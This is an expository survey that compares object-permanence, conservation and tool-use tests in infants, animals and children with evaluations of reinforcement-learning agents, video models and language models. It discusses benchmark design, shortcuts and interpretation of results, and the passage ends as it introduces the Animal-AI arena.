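A young infant might know where a toy is and still be unable to reach for it. The violation-of-expectation method avoids this problem by measuring how long infants look at something.

In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over, as if the box were gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. They had already seen the full swing many times, so if they had only wanted novelty, they should have looked longer at the possible event. Later experiments found signs of object permanence at 3.5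 months, long before infants pass the search tests.

The method requires little of the subject, but a long look is ambiguous because an impossible event may also contain more movement or an unusual pattern. Experimenters therefore try to make the possible and impossible events as similar as they can in every other respect.

### How a container misled researchers about dogs

Early studies concluded that dogs lack object permanence because they did poorly on invisible displacement tasks. As Voudouris and colleagues recount, later research found that the dogs were following the container instead of the reward. One study they cite, Müller et al. (2014), found that a moving container also made dogs worse at visible displacement. That is strong evidence against the early conclusion, since visible displacement doesn't require a dog to work out an unseen movement. Studies using several other measures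 now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

A subject can fail a hidden-object test for at least three different reasons, and each requires a different check.

| Failure | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Not seeing the object or its movement | The subject also fails when nothing is hidden |
| Not retaining the object | The subject succeeds when the object stays in view, and no trace of the object remains once it is hidden |
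| Retaining the object without using it | A trace of the object remains, but choices or predictions don't reflect it |

Experimenters find it hard to tell whether an animal has forgotten a hidden object or remembers it but fails to use the memory, because they can mostly observe only behaviour. Researchers studying an open-weight language model can also look for a representation of the object in the model's activations.

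### Agents that have to fetch a hidden reward

The closest machine version of a search task is O-PIAAGETS, a battery that runs in a simulated 3D arena called Animal-AI. It contains more than 13,000 test instances, according to *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used three of its tasks:

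- **Cups.** A reward falls into one of three walled areas, and the agent must choose which ramp to climb. It cannot climb back out of a wrong choice.
- **Holes.** From a large ramp, the agent sees a reward fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes, and must then drop into the right hole.
- **Rolling reward.** A reward rolls behind a wall on one side. In some versions the lights go out while the reward is still midway between the two sides, so the agent has to infer where it went.

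Each task had a control condition in which the reward stayed visible, for example because the walls were transparent or the holes were shallow. Using several tasks also helps rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on one task can fail on another. An agent that goes to the last place it saw the reward can solve the cup and hole tasks without object permanence, but it will fail when the lights go out. Always looking behind the largest wall will often lead an agent to the rolling reward, but it won't help with three identical cups.

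The researchers tested two kinds of RL agent: PPO, which is model-free, and Dreamer-v3, which learns a transition model of its surroundings. They trained five versions of each on different sets of tasks. For comparison, they ran agents that acted at random and a "heuristic" agent that had no memory and followed fixed rules. It approached any reward it could see, avoided danger and walked around walls. Thirty children aged four to seven played some of the same tasks.

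The children passed 73.6% of their tasks, and the heuristic agent passed 42.8% of the full set. The best RL agent, a version of Dreamer, passed 20.2%. The table gives the percentage passed for each type of task.

| | Random agents | Heuristic agent | Dreamer, trained on basic tasks | Dreamer, also trained on all visible versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks | 34.4 | 98.5 | 80.5 | 18.3 |
| Cups, visible | 12.5 | 41.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
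| Cups, hidden | 6.7 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Holes, visible | 8.7 | 58.0 | 44.2 | 70.4 |
| Holes, hidden | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Rolling reward, visible | 7.2 | 68.4 | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Rolling reward, hidden | 3.1 | about 48 | 6.7 | 21.4 |

The cup results provide very little evidence about object permanence, because Dreamer also failed when the reward was visible. The hole results are more informative. The version of Dreamer trained only on basic tasks had not seen either kind of hole before, and it scored 44.2% when the reward was visible but only 3.7% when it was hidden. The heuristic agent, which has no memory, showed the same kind of drop. A version of Dreamer trained on 300 of the hidden-object tasks still passed only 5.7% of the hidden holes.

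The second Dreamer did much better than the random agents on the hidden rolling reward. But the heuristic agent did even better without remembering anything, so beating the random agents on this task is not evidence of object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust evidence of object permanence.

However, these agents were weak. They were trained for at most 10 million steps, and Dreamer got much worse at the basic tasks as its training broadened. The results show that an agent can learn a transition model and still lose track of hidden objects, but they don't show how a larger or better-trained agent would do.

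### Judging whether a video is possible

Researchers can give a vision-language model a violation-of-expectation test by showing it a video and asking whether the events are plausible. Models performed near chance on GRASP, an early benchmark of this kind from 2024.

More recently, *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested VLMs on videos in which someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups. This is a form of invisible displacement, because the ball moves while inside a container. Every model scored near chance, including large models and those that reason before answering.

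When models answered wrongly, some gave only a final answer, while others, such as Kimi K2.5, described the shuffling vaguely and never said which cups had changed places. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash listed the swaps and reasoned coherently from the list, but they misidentified which cups moved or included swaps that had not happened. These errors look like failures of seeing, because a person with perfect object permanence would also choose the wrong cup if given the same false list.

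Another approach measures surprise directly instead of asking the model a question. When a video model predicts missing parts of a clip, its prediction error serves the same purpose as an infant's looking time. The 2019 IntPhys benchmark pairs possible videos with impossible ones and counts a pair as correct if the model's error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, applied this method to V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Its ViT-H version scored 84.2%. On IntPhys 2, a 2025 successor with more complex scenes, it scored between 52.8% and 54.0%, barely above chance.

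Xie and Alanwar also tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of magic tricks in which people had rated the surprising moments. The model's prediction error followed the amount of movement in the video, not the moments that surprised people. A high error, like an infant's long look, can therefore be caused by movement rather than surprise.

### What a video model retains of a hidden ball

To find out what V-JEPA 2 retains, Xie and Alanwar looked inside it. The model has two parts. An encoder processes the visible patches of a video, and a predictor uses the result to estimate what the encoder would produce for the missing ones. The researchers left both parts as released and tested them in four steps:

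1. They rendered pairs of short videos in which a ball moves across a textured background. In one, the ball continues along its path. In the other, it vanishes halfway.
2. From that halfway point on, they hid the ball's path from the model, leaving the rest of the picture visible. The two videos now looked identical to it.
3. The predictor filled in the hidden path.
4. They compared this prediction with the encoder's own description of each full video, and recorded which one it was closer to.

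They repeated this for 60 scenes and counted how often the prediction was closer to the video with the ball. They also measured by how much, using a signed distance:

*e* = (‖*ẑ* − *z*<sub>absent</sub>‖ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*<sub>present</sub>‖) / ‖*z*<sub>present</sub> − *z*<sub>absent</sub>‖

Here *ẑ* is the prediction, and the other two terms are the encoder's descriptions of the videos without and with the ball. A positive *e* means the prediction is closer to the video with the ball.

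A model without memory would fill the path with background and score near zero, so 50% is not the right baseline. The researchers therefore ran a control condition in which no ball ever appeared, and calculated the score of a model that copied its last view of the scene. The table shows how often ViT-H's predictor favoured the ball.

| Time since the ball was visible | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
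|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Control for the moving ball | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Control for the stationary ball | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Copy of the last view, stationary ball | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

V-JEPA 2's predictor lost track of a moving ball almost at once. It did better with a stationary ball, but still worse than copying the last frame would have. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, the predictor favoured the ball in only 5% of scenes after half a second. The smaller and larger versions of the model did no better overall.

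Two linear probes help locate the problem. One showed that the encoder registered the ball perfectly when it was visible. The other read a closed box's contents from the encoder with 91–100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds tested. But when the researchers applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in the box in just 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. The predictor hardly used information that the encoder had, which is the third kind of failure. However, the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so the probe doesn't show that the encoder could carry the memory into a later clip.

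The predictor also kept some trace of the ball, but it was too weak to change the outcome of the comparison. Xie and Alanwar placed the predictor's output on a scale from 0 (ball absent) to 1 (ball present). Half a second after a moving ball disappeared, the output was 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball.

The main test also underestimated at least one size of V-JEPA 2, ViT-H. The model learned from videos with about 90% of the picture hidden, but the main test left most of it visible. When the researchers hid 90% of the surroundings too, ViT-H kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two sizes still lost it within about 0.3 seconds. The predictor probably relies on earlier frames only when it can't fill a gap from neighbouring patches, although the experiments don't prove this.

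Videos of a real hand produced a different failure. The researchers added an image of a coin to videos of open palms that then closed. A probe on the encoder detected the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% after it closed, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder itself had lost the information about the coin, so a better predictor alone could not have recovered it.

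NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1-4B works differently, predicting each piece of a video from the pieces before it. Xie and Alanwar measured the probability it gave to a ball being in a box when the box opened. For a moving box, this probability was much higher if a ball had gone in than if the scene had never contained a ball, but no higher than if the ball had left the picture as the box closed. The model had kept the information that there was a ball somewhere, but not that it was in the box. For a stationary box, the probability was higher if the ball had gone in than in either of the other cases.

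These results all come from a few models tested on simple rendered scenes. The researchers also had no model with a known good memory to confirm that a perfect score is possible without special training.

### Whether training can supply what is missing

Xie and Alanwar next trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which balls go into boxes. It then favoured the ball in the moving box in 100% of scenes, even after nearly three seconds, while the rate stayed at zero in both control conditions. This success is unsurprising because the same program rendered the training and test scenes. With natural video as the background, the rate was still 85–97%.

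However, the predictor applied what it had learned rigidly. In another test, the last frames showed that the ball was no longer on its path, but the predictor kept placing it there for much of the hidden period. Xie and Alanwar describe this as a prior (a built-in expectation) that later evidence did not revise.

The container training also raised the model's score on the 2019 IntPhys benchmark from 84.2% to 93.3%, but it made no difference on IntPhys 2. The 2019 gain is not good evidence of better object permanence, because other training sets also raised the score. Similar scenes without the container training raised it to about 94%, although the resulting model still lost track of balls in boxes. Even scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%. A benchmark score can therefore improve a great deal without the ability that the benchmark is supposed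 to measure.

Training the encoder as well, on videos of real hands, gave somewhat better evidence of transfer. The trained model could tell a hand that still held a coin from one whose coin had been removed, and from one that had never held a coin. It did this for two people whose videos were not in the training set, but the test had only four events. It was much less reliable on videos of magicians' hands. The training also lowered the model's score on the 2019 benchmark to about 29%, well below chance.

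In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained video-generating models on a much larger scale. They wrote 150 programs that each draw many versions of one scene. Ninety concern object permanence, with scenes such as balls going through tunnels, screens sliding in front of toys, and cups swapping places. The other 60 concern solidity, such as whether a ball stops at a hole too small for it. Each program produced 10,000 training videos, for a total of 1.5 million.

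For the test, the researchers took two new videos from each program and split each in two just before the important event. Each model received the first part with a text description and had to generate the rest. The researchers compared their own model, PWM-WROP, which they had adapted from NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano and trained, with 13 others. Twenty human raters chose the better result from each pair they were shown, without knowing which models had made them.

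The researchers turned 361 of these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, raters should prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

| Model | What it does with the first half | Elo rating | Comparisons won (ties count as half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Uses it as a reference and makes a new video | 1724 | 77.9% |
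| MiniMax H3 | Uses it as a reference and makes a new video | 1724 | 77.9% |
| PWM-WROP | Continues it | 1680 | 73.1% |
| Seedance 2.5 | Uses it as a reference and makes a new video | 1650 | 69.6% |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Repaints it frame by frame | 1518 | 52.9% |
| Grok Imagine | Continues it | 1457 | 44.2% |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues it | 1248 | 19.2% |

PWM-WROP scored well above the other models that continue a video. Its lead of about 222 points over Grok Imagine implies that raters would prefer it about 78% of the time. Its best result was first place on scenes where a screen hides stationary objects, and its worst was eighth place on collisions, although it was trained on both.

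Individual videos illustrate the errors. In one scene, a ball sits under the front cup of three on a turntable, which then makes a half-turn. PWM-WROP lifted the cup now at the back and revealed the ball. Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly but showed the ball under the cup now at the front. In another scene, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced four.

The comparison does not establish that the training caused PWM-WROP's lead, because the other models differ from it in many ways. The ranking does not include Cosmos3-Nano before the extra training, which would have been the natural control. The exam also does not test transfer, because the same 150 programs produced both the training videos and the exam. PWM-WROP was therefore tested on new examples of situations it had been trained on thousands of times. Leaving some programs out of training would have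 tested transfer, for instance by training on drawers and carts and testing on cups. Experimenters gave the rooks altered tubes for the same reason.

The ratings have other limits as a measure of object permanence. Raters also considered whether a video moved naturally and matched the text. They only compared models with each other, so even the best-ranked model might get many scenes wrong. Seven of the 14 models repaint the first half frame by frame and cannot properly show what happens next, so their low rankings are partly due to their interface.

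### Learning about objects from a child's point of view

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) asked how much a model can learn from the visual experience of young children. They trained it on 868 hours of first-person video recorded by children between about five months and five years old. During training, the model received one full frame and 10% of a second frame from less than half a second later, and predicted the rest of the second frame.

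The model then did well at several tasks without further training. On short videos of a hand moving objects, it scored close to 100% in most categories, including whether an object moves as one piece and what happens when someone moves its support. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well.

Aw and colleagues point out that none of this tested object permanence, because that requires memory across many frames and their model works with two. V-JEPA 2 also scored close to 100% on most of the same hand videos, yet Xie and Alanwar found that it quickly loses track of hidden balls. A model can evidently predict how visible objects move without keeping track of hidden ones.

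Scores also depended on how the answer was read out of the model. Aw and colleagues found an object's outline by shifting one small patch of it and checking which other parts of the predicted picture moved with it. When they replaced this kind of readout with a simpler comparison of the model's internal features, the same trained model did worse on all three tasks they checked. A poor score from one readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

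### Conservation

Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. When someone pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, the level rises but the amount stays the same. Conservation differs from object permanence because the water can stay in view the whole time. The difficulty is in following the change and working out what it didn't affect.

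Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 VLMs on conservation of number, length, volume and size. They made 192 videos in which the quantity stays the same, such as when someone spreads out a row of coins. Each had a matching control in which the quantity changes, such as when someone adds a coin. Models received between 3 and 16 frames from a video and chose among three answers, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

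The models' average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, compared with 98% for six people who answered a sample of the questions. Models that did better on the original videos tended to do worse on the controls, because many answered "the same" whatever had happened. Without the controls, this habit would have looked like an understanding of conservation.

Under a stricter score, a model was correct only if it got both videos in a pair right, and 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%. Luo and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 33.3%, but two independent guesses would both be right only about 11% of the time. The three models above 33.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision) therefore did much better than guessing, though far worse than people. All three date from 2025, so the "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for VLMs in general.

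To find out why models tended to answer "the same", the researchers replaced every frame with a blank white image. On the questions where "the same" was correct, 62 models gave that answer 85.7% of the time, compared with about 60% with the real frames. The wording of the question was evidently enough to prompt the answer. The real frames made models less likely to answer "the same", but did not reliably lead them to the right answer.

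Neither adding frames nor defining conservation in the prompt consistently improved performance. Asking models to reason step by step made them slightly worse at number and length. The researchers also measured attention to each frame in one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model wrongly answered "the same", it gave more weight to the first frame and less to later ones than when it correctly noticed a change. It was also more confident in these wrong answers than in its correct ones. This suggests that the model did not update its representation of the starting scene, but attention weights alone cannot establish the cause.

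## Means-end reasoning and the choice of tools

In a string-pulling test, the string is already tied to the food. An animal with a loose stick must first bring the stick into contact with the food, then push or pull in a direction that helps. Psychologists use tool tasks to test means-end reasoning because an animal that understands what the stick does to the food should still succeed when the apparatus changes. For years, their main test of causal understanding in animals was the trap-tube, according to *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, a study of an alternative test in which birds drop stones into water to raise floating food.

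### The trap-tube

The rooks described earlier faced one form of this task. In the standard apparatus, the trap is a closed container under a hole in the floor of a horizontal tube, and the food lies beside the hole. The animal has to use a stick to push the food away from the hole and out of the tube.

The original study, Visalberghi and Limongelli's *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave 140 trials each to four monkeys that could already push food out of a plain tube. Three stayed at chance. The fourth got 95% right over its last 60 trials, but further tests showed it was using a rule about distance.

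A distance rule can work because of the tube's geometry. Suppose the tube is 40 cm long, the trap is in the middle at 20 cm, and the food is at 24 cm. The animal must push from the left end, which is 24 cm from the food, while the right end is only 16 cm away. If the food is on the other side of the trap, the right end is both correct and farther away. "Use the end farther from the food" therefore always succeeds when the trap is in the middle. If the experimenter moves the trap to 28 cm and leaves the food at 24 cm, the left end is still farther, but pushing from there sends the food into the trap.

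In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) showed that the two chimpanzees that learned their task were not relying on a distance rule. They concluded that both chimpanzees probably understood how the stick affected the food.

Another control turns the tube upside down, so that the trap is above the food and cannot catch it. Researchers expected an animal with a mere habit to keep avoiding the trap and one that understood it to stop. Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, explain why neither result is easy to interpret. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so doing so isn't a mistake. An animal that stops avoiding the trap may see the inverted tube as a new problem. Adult humans also fail critical controls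 in trap-tube research, although they presumably understand how holes work.

| Version of the tube | What the animal does | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trap in the middle | Fails | Very little, since the stick may be the difficulty |
| Trap in the middle | Succeeds | Understanding, or a rule about distance or the trap's position |
| Trap off centre | Succeeds | Something better than the distance rule |
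| Upside down | Keeps avoiding the trap | A habit, or harmless caution |
| Upside down | Stops avoiding the trap | Understanding, or failure to recognise the tube |
| Fake trap that looks the same but has no hole | Stops avoiding the trap | Attention to the hole itself |
| New layout with the same working parts | Succeeds at once | Understanding that is not tied to one tube |

Martin-Ordas and Call used the fake trap with eight apes that had already solved the ordinary tube, and four of them behaved differently depending on whether there was a hole. Animals have more trouble when the tube's appearance changes. In the rook experiment, seven birds learned two trap problems, but only one did well on further tests that kept the causal relations and changed how the tube looked.

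Having to use a stick accounts for some of the failures. In a related test, two rakes lie on a table, one positioned to drag food across a hole and the other across solid surface. Fewer than 10% of chimpanzees learned to choose correctly within 20 trials. When experimenters let the animals place the rake themselves, 74% succeeded within 10 trials. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues built a version of the trap task that needed no tool. All eight chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, although it took them 40 to 100 trials, and one transferred what it had learned to two tasks with no visual cue in common.

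In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, Voelter and Call had apes move a reward through a maze with traps, using either their fingers or a stick. The apes using their fingers did better and, to some extent, planned several moves ahead. Voelter and Call suggest that using a stick overloads an ape's attention because it has to monitor two relations at once, one between the stick and the food and the other between the food and the surface.

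### Trap-tubes for reinforcement learning agents

In *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019) built simulated trap-tubes on a 12 × 12 grid, which is far simpler to perceive than Animal-AI's 3D arena. The agent received the whole grid as input, and it could step in four directions and drag a tool. The food lay in an enclosure with barriers on two sides, a trap on the third and an exit on the fourth. Only the food could pass through the exit, so the agent had to use the tool to get it out. The agent earned a reward only if it reached the food within 50 steps.

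The researchers trained agents with PPO, a model-free method, on one fixed layout. PPO alone never solved the puzzle in five training runs, probably because an agent acting at random almost never earns the reward. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicted badly, all five runs succeeded, after about 102,000 attempts on average. But these agents failed every altered version, except where the random changes reproduced the original.

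In a second experiment, the agents trained on a mixture of altered puzzles. The table shows how many they then solved with the curiosity bonus.

| Change to the puzzle | What differs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| "Perceptual" | Positions, sizes and orientations | 2% |
| "Structural" | The colours that mark each kind of object | 0% |
| "Symbolic" | The tool swaps appearance with another object, such as the trap | 40.2% |
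| All three | | 24.4% |

The labels come from research on apes, where "structural" knowledge means a grasp of what traps and barriers do, and recolouring a grid doesn't test that. Oddly, the symbolic change is also supposed to be the hardest, yet scores were far higher on every set that included it than on those that didn't. This could be partly because the tool can "swap" with itself, which leaves the puzzle unchanged. With four kinds of object to draw from, that would happen about a quarter of the time.

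The first experiment is easier to interpret, and it shows that an agent can solve a trap-tube perfectly without learning anything it can use on the next one. This is weak evidence about whether RL agents could learn more general knowledge of tools, because an agent trained on only one tube cannot tell that the hole matters and the colour doesn't. A rook, by contrast, has handled objects all its life before the experiment. Wenke and colleagues expected that the same agents might master the altered puzzles with enough computing power.

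### The 2023 comparison with children

Unlike animals, language models have been trained on descriptions of many objects but have never handled any. Researchers mostly test them by naming a job, ruling out the usual tool and asking which of several other objects would work instead.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) designed such a test in *Imitation versus Innovation* to separate knowledge of familiar associations from knowledge of what causes what. They argued that language models are best understood as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which passes on what people already know. If so, a model should be good at familiar associations but poor at finding new uses for things, which requires causal knowledge.

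One problem was to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot, and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has the right shape for the job. In the "innovation" question, participants chose an object to draw the circle with. In the "imitation" question, they chose the object that went best with a compass. A participant who relied on association would choose the ruler both times, which is right only for the imitation question.

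GPT-4 scored 83.3% on the association question, close to the adults' 84.9%. Adults scored 95.7% on the innovation question and children aged three to seven scored 85.2%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4 and 58.9% for GPT-3.5. Guessing would give 33%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for tool innovation. Yiu made a stronger claim in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, saying that these models "can summarize conventional wisdom" but cannot change or improve on it as a young human can.

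The numbers don't support the conclusion that language models cannot innovate. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out that GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody inferred that children cannot innovate.

### New problems, more distractors and pictures

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems so that models could not have memorised the answers. In each problem the usual tool was missing, and the model had to choose from four other objects: two associated with the tool but unsuitable, one irrelevant, and one unrelated to the tool that would work. For example, the options for taking a hot cake out of the oven without oven mittens were a saucepan lid, a chef's hat, a balloon and a beach towel (the correct answer).

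The first experiment compared 100 British adults with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each model answered the full set 25 times at each of three temperature settings, which control how much its answers vary. It was instructed to name only the chosen object. Ten further runs used a chain-of-thought prompt with instructions to assess each object separately before choosing.

People got about 86% right. With the short-answer prompt, GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower, depending on the temperature, which agrees with the 2023 finding. With chain-of-thought, it reached 85% and no longer differed significantly from people. GPT-3.5 averaged 47 points below people across all settings, although chain-of-thought helped it too.

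GPT-3.5's written reasoning shows where it went wrong. In one problem, the task was to carry water without a glass, and the correct choice was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose the cap in 10% of runs and GPT-4o in all of them. GPT-3.5 objected that a swimming cap is meant to keep water out, but didn't infer that it could also hold water in. For sweeping a floor, GPT-3.5 rejected a wig every time because it isn't a cleaning tool, while GPT-4o compared the hair to a broom's bristles and chose it every time.

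The second experiment had 296 human participants and added two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard prompt now allowed models to explain their answers. One new condition added five wrong answers, for a total of nine options, four of them associated with the missing tool. Another replaced the names of the four objects with pictures. The table gives the percentage correct, with a dash where the researchers did not run a test.

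| | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 86.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain-of-thought | 81.0 | – | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 52.3 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | – |
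| Claude 3 Sonnet, chain-of-thought | 55.0 | – | – |
| Guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 |

The extra options lowered all scores, and GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5's fell about as much as people's. This condition also helps rule out a shortcut in which a model has learned that the obvious object is never the answer in puzzles like these. A model that discarded everything associated with the missing tool and guessed among the rest would score 50% with four options and 20% with nine, far below GPT-4o's 81% and 71%.

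Using pictures did not significantly change the scores of people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5's score fell by 28 points. Claude had solved most of the same problems in words, so its low score with pictures is weak evidence that it didn't know what the objects could do. Chain-of-thought prompting recovered 12 of the 28 points.

Chain-of-thought added about five points on average, less than in the first experiment, probably because the new standard prompt already let models reason. Much of the gap between GPT-4o and people in the first experiment therefore came from an interface artifact, the instruction to answer in a few words. Yiu and colleagues did not test chain-of-thought, so part of GPT-4's deficit in 2023 could have the same cause.

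Gjerde and colleagues found that, on new problems, GPT-4o set association aside when function required it about as often as adults did. This overturns the broad reading of the 2023 study, that systems trained this way can't do so. The results don't show that the 2023 scores were wrong, because the problems and models were different and no children took part. They also don't settle whether language alone is enough, since GPT-4o was trained on images too. And 20 problems is a small sample, which having a model answer each problem many times doesn't enlarge.

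### Finding the part that does the work

Choosing a whole object from a short list is a fairly coarse test. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, asked models to identify which part of an object would do the job and why. They first used language models to help build a database of 4,000 everyday objects. It links each object *e* to its parts *P*(*e*), each part *p* to its attributes *A*(*p*), and those attributes to the uses *F*(*p*) that they make possible:

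*e* → *P*(*e*) → *A*(*p*) → *F*(*p*)

A key, for example, has a serrated edge, which is hard and toothed, so the key can cut the tape on a box. The researchers worked backwards from chains of reasoning like this to create 14,000 text problems, each requiring an unusual but physically plausible use of an object.

The ten models tested could often name a plausible object, but their performance fell by over 60% when they also had to identify the right part and the physical property that made it work. Larger models were only slightly better, and all the models did worse on rarer uses. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which are strong at logical reasoning, found fewer new uses than Qwen3-32B, a much less prominent open model from Alibaba.

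Chain-of-thought brought little improvement here. In a preliminary test on 100 older problems, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to list the tools, break them into parts and infer the properties of each. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the solutions from 1 to 5. The average score for physical feasibility rose only from 3.44 to 3.52, and solutions written without the procedure scored higher on creativity. This is consistent with Gjerde and colleagues' results, because GPT-4.1-mini was already free to write out a full solution, so the procedure had less to add than for a model restricted to naming one object.

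The drop of over 60% is hard to interpret because an exact match with a database is a strict standard for a creative task. A household object often has more than one part that would work. A proposal to pry a box open with the key's tip shows an understanding of the problem, even if the database lists the serrated edge. Some of the drop probably reflects real errors, since models also named properties that the objects didn't have.

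The same group then presented the problems as pictures in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). A model receives an image of a scene and a description of the job. Before answering, it can request a closer view of any object, then of any part of that object. The researchers deliberately included wrong objects, some with a part that looked suitable but lacked one decisive property, and others that simply belonged in the scene.

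Even the best models solved fewer than 25% of the 333 test problems. They often focused on a prominent but useless object, failed to call up a view of the part that mattered, or reported properties that the image didn't show. In the best case, additional training more than doubled the performance of Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models. The training used example searches and pairs of good and bad reasoning, all built from the same database as the test, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of problems.

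### How much the description gives away

A tool problem posed in words removes much of the work an animal has to do. The cake question states the goal, names the missing tool and lists four separate objects, one of which is sure to work. An ape has to pick the useful things out of its surroundings, notice which features matter, and keep track of them while it moves a stick. Seed and colleagues' chimpanzees all learned to avoid a trap once they no longer had to use a tool. This suggests that a large part of the difficulty lies in the work that a written question removes, and so a model that chooses the beach towel has done only the easy part.

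The question lists objects without saying what they can do. One is a swimming cap, and the model has to work out that something waterproof and flexible will hold water if you turn it over. The wording can't have given the whole answer away, because GPT-3.5 received the same words as GPT-4o and nearly always chose wrongly. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that the cap was waterproof, but it lacked the step from a property to a new use, which means-end reasoning requires.

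The reply works less well for properties that people seldom write down. A system trained on text can infer a good deal from the name "swimming cap", because people often mention that swimming caps are waterproof, but they rarely mention that the edge of a ruler will cut through a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues included that problem, and 80% of people chose the ruler, perhaps because they knew how a cucumber feels under a blade. Both GPT models did very badly and tended to choose a vegetable peeler. This is only one problem out of 20, but we should expect this kind of failure from a model that depends on what others have described.

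The picture tests remove some of the help. GPT-4o did as well with photographs of the objects as with their names, so it didn't need the objects named for it. But each picture showed only one candidate, and the goal was still given in words. In Qian and colleagues' scenes, the model has to find the candidates and decide what to examine, and scores are very low. This fits the objection, but the scenes also demand an exact part and more steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description. A better experiment would give the same models the same problems in several forms, first with the relevant properties described, then with the objects only named, then with each object pictured alone, and finally with all the objects in one cluttered scene.

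A task that only requires choosing a tool does not test using it. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) combines choice and use by giving a robot both a vision-language model (VLM) and a physics simulator. The robot starts with a skill it has learned using an ordinary tool. The system changes that tool's properties in simulation and checks whether the job would still succeed, which reveals the properties that matter. If a successful version resembles some other object, the robot tries that object in the real world. The VLM contributes common sense about objects, but the simulator tests whether the substitute would work, so the robot's success is not evidence that the VLM alone could have predicted the physical outcome.

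## Animal-AI and language models steering an agent in a 3D arena

In Animal-AI, the simulated 3D arena used for the object permanence battery described earlier, the subject must find its reward, judge how far away it is and steer around obstacles to reach it. By comparison, a model that picks a beach towel from a list only has to name it. The designers intended the arena for RL agents, and in 2024 researchers connected language models to it.

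### The arena and its tests

Every test takes place in a fenced square of 40 by 40 units. The agent is a sphere one unit wide that can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. It gets a camera view from its own position, and a physics engine makes objects fall, roll and collide.

Coloured balls act as food. Green and yellow balls add to the score, red ones reduce it, and larger balls count for more. Touching a green or red ball also ends the test, so an agent should leave the green one until last. Red patches of floor end the test with a penalty, and orange ones make points drain away twice as fast. Experimenters can add ramps, tunnels, transparent walls and pushable blocks. They can also start the agent on a blue platform, which it can step off but not climb back onto, so it cannot reverse its first choice.

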